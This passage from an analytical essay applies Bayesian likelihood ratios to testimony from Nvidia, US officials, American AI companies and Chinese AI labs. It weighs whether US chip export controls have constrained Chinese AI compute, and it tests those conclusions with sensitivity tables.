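| Liang | 5 (3 to 8) | 3 (2 to 5) | 1.5 (1 to 2.5) |
| Other Chinese AI companies | 2 (1.5 to 3) | 2 (1.5 to 3) | 2 (1.2 to 3) |
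| All groups multiplied | 54 (9 to 360) | 9.7 (2.5 to 50) | 3.2 (0.8 to 17) |
| Probability, starting from 50% | 98% (90 to 99.7%) | 91% (72 to 98%) | 76% (43 to 94%) |

Nvidia's ratios are all close to 1. Huang conceded that America has a huge lead in compute, but he was arguing that selling to China was safe. His claim that China does well without Nvidia counts slightly against claim 2, though he would probably say this whether or not it was true. On claim 3, Nvidia's lost sales suggest that Chinese labs would have bought many more chips, but Huang's claim that Huawei filled the gap suggests the opposite.

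Officials and analysts get a ratio of 3 on claim 1, mainly because McGuire published a calculation whose conclusion holds even if its inputs are far off. Their other ratios are low because they can't see what Chinese labs would do with more chips, and many of them would defend the controls whether or not they worked.

American AI companies get 1.5 on claim 2 because they know what extra compute does for a model. They add little on claim 1, since Amodei took his count of DeepSeek's chips from SemiAnalysis. They get 0.9 on claim 3 even though they support the controls. Anthropic would have praised the controls in any case, so its praise is weak evidence, but it also admits that Chinese labs lack capital as well, which goes against its own argument.

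Liang's ratio on claim 1 is 5, and it would be higher if DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. His ratio on claim 2 is 3 because he and his company said similar things to different audiences in 2024, 2025 and 2026. His ratio on claim 3 is only 1.5 because he blamed China's lower investment and crowded industry as well as American restrictions.

The other Chinese companies disagree among themselves, so the group gets a 2 on each claim. On claim 2, Lau's warning that Tencent's next model would take longer to train counts for more than his earlier assurances, but Tang Jie doubted that bigger models would be worthwhile without new ideas. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 has since provided some evidence against Tang's view. According to Huxiu's summary, Moonshot's researchers wrote that they had done too little to scale up the main stage of training, and had missed the problem because letting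 models compute for longer before answering brought quick gains. They considered this lack of scaling an important reason why the gap with the best models had grown. K3, which they did scale up, came close to those models on several major tests.

Lau and Wu both told shareholders that an American rule would hurt their companies. That is good evidence that the rule matters, but weaker evidence that all the controls together have reduced Chinese labs' compute by as much as claim 3 requires.

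Some of the groups may be less independent than they look. Liang and Lau, for example, both had reason to blame Washington for their companies' problems. One way to allow for this is to treat each group as half as informative by replacing its ratio with the square root, so that a 4 becomes a 2 and a 0.81 becomes a 0.9. The next table shows the effect of that discount, and of leaving out each group in turn.

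| Change to the calculation | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 76% |
| Square root of every ratio | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Without Nvidia | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Without US officials and analysts | 95% | 89% | 73% |
| Without American AI companies | 98% | 87% | 78% |
| Without Liang | 92% | 76% | 68% |
| Without other Chinese AI companies | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| Without any Chinese witness | 84% | 62% | 52% |

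Claim 1 holds under all of these changes. Claim 2 holds up fairly well, but most of its support comes from the Chinese companies, the only witnesses who can see what their own researchers lack.

Claim 3 is much less secure. Nvidia, US officials, American analysts and American AI companies have argued about the effect of the controls for years, but on these numbers all their statements together should raise a listener's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 52%. Most of them would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, and the remaining evidence partly cancels out.

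A reader who trusts the officials and analysts more, and gives them a ratio of 3 on claim 3 instead of 1.2, would end up 89% confident in the claim. A reader who started at only 25% and kept the original ratios would end up at about 52%. If every ratio were at the bottom of its range, the testimony would count slightly against the claim. So reasonable people can hear the same witnesses and still disagree about how much of the shortage the controls have caused.
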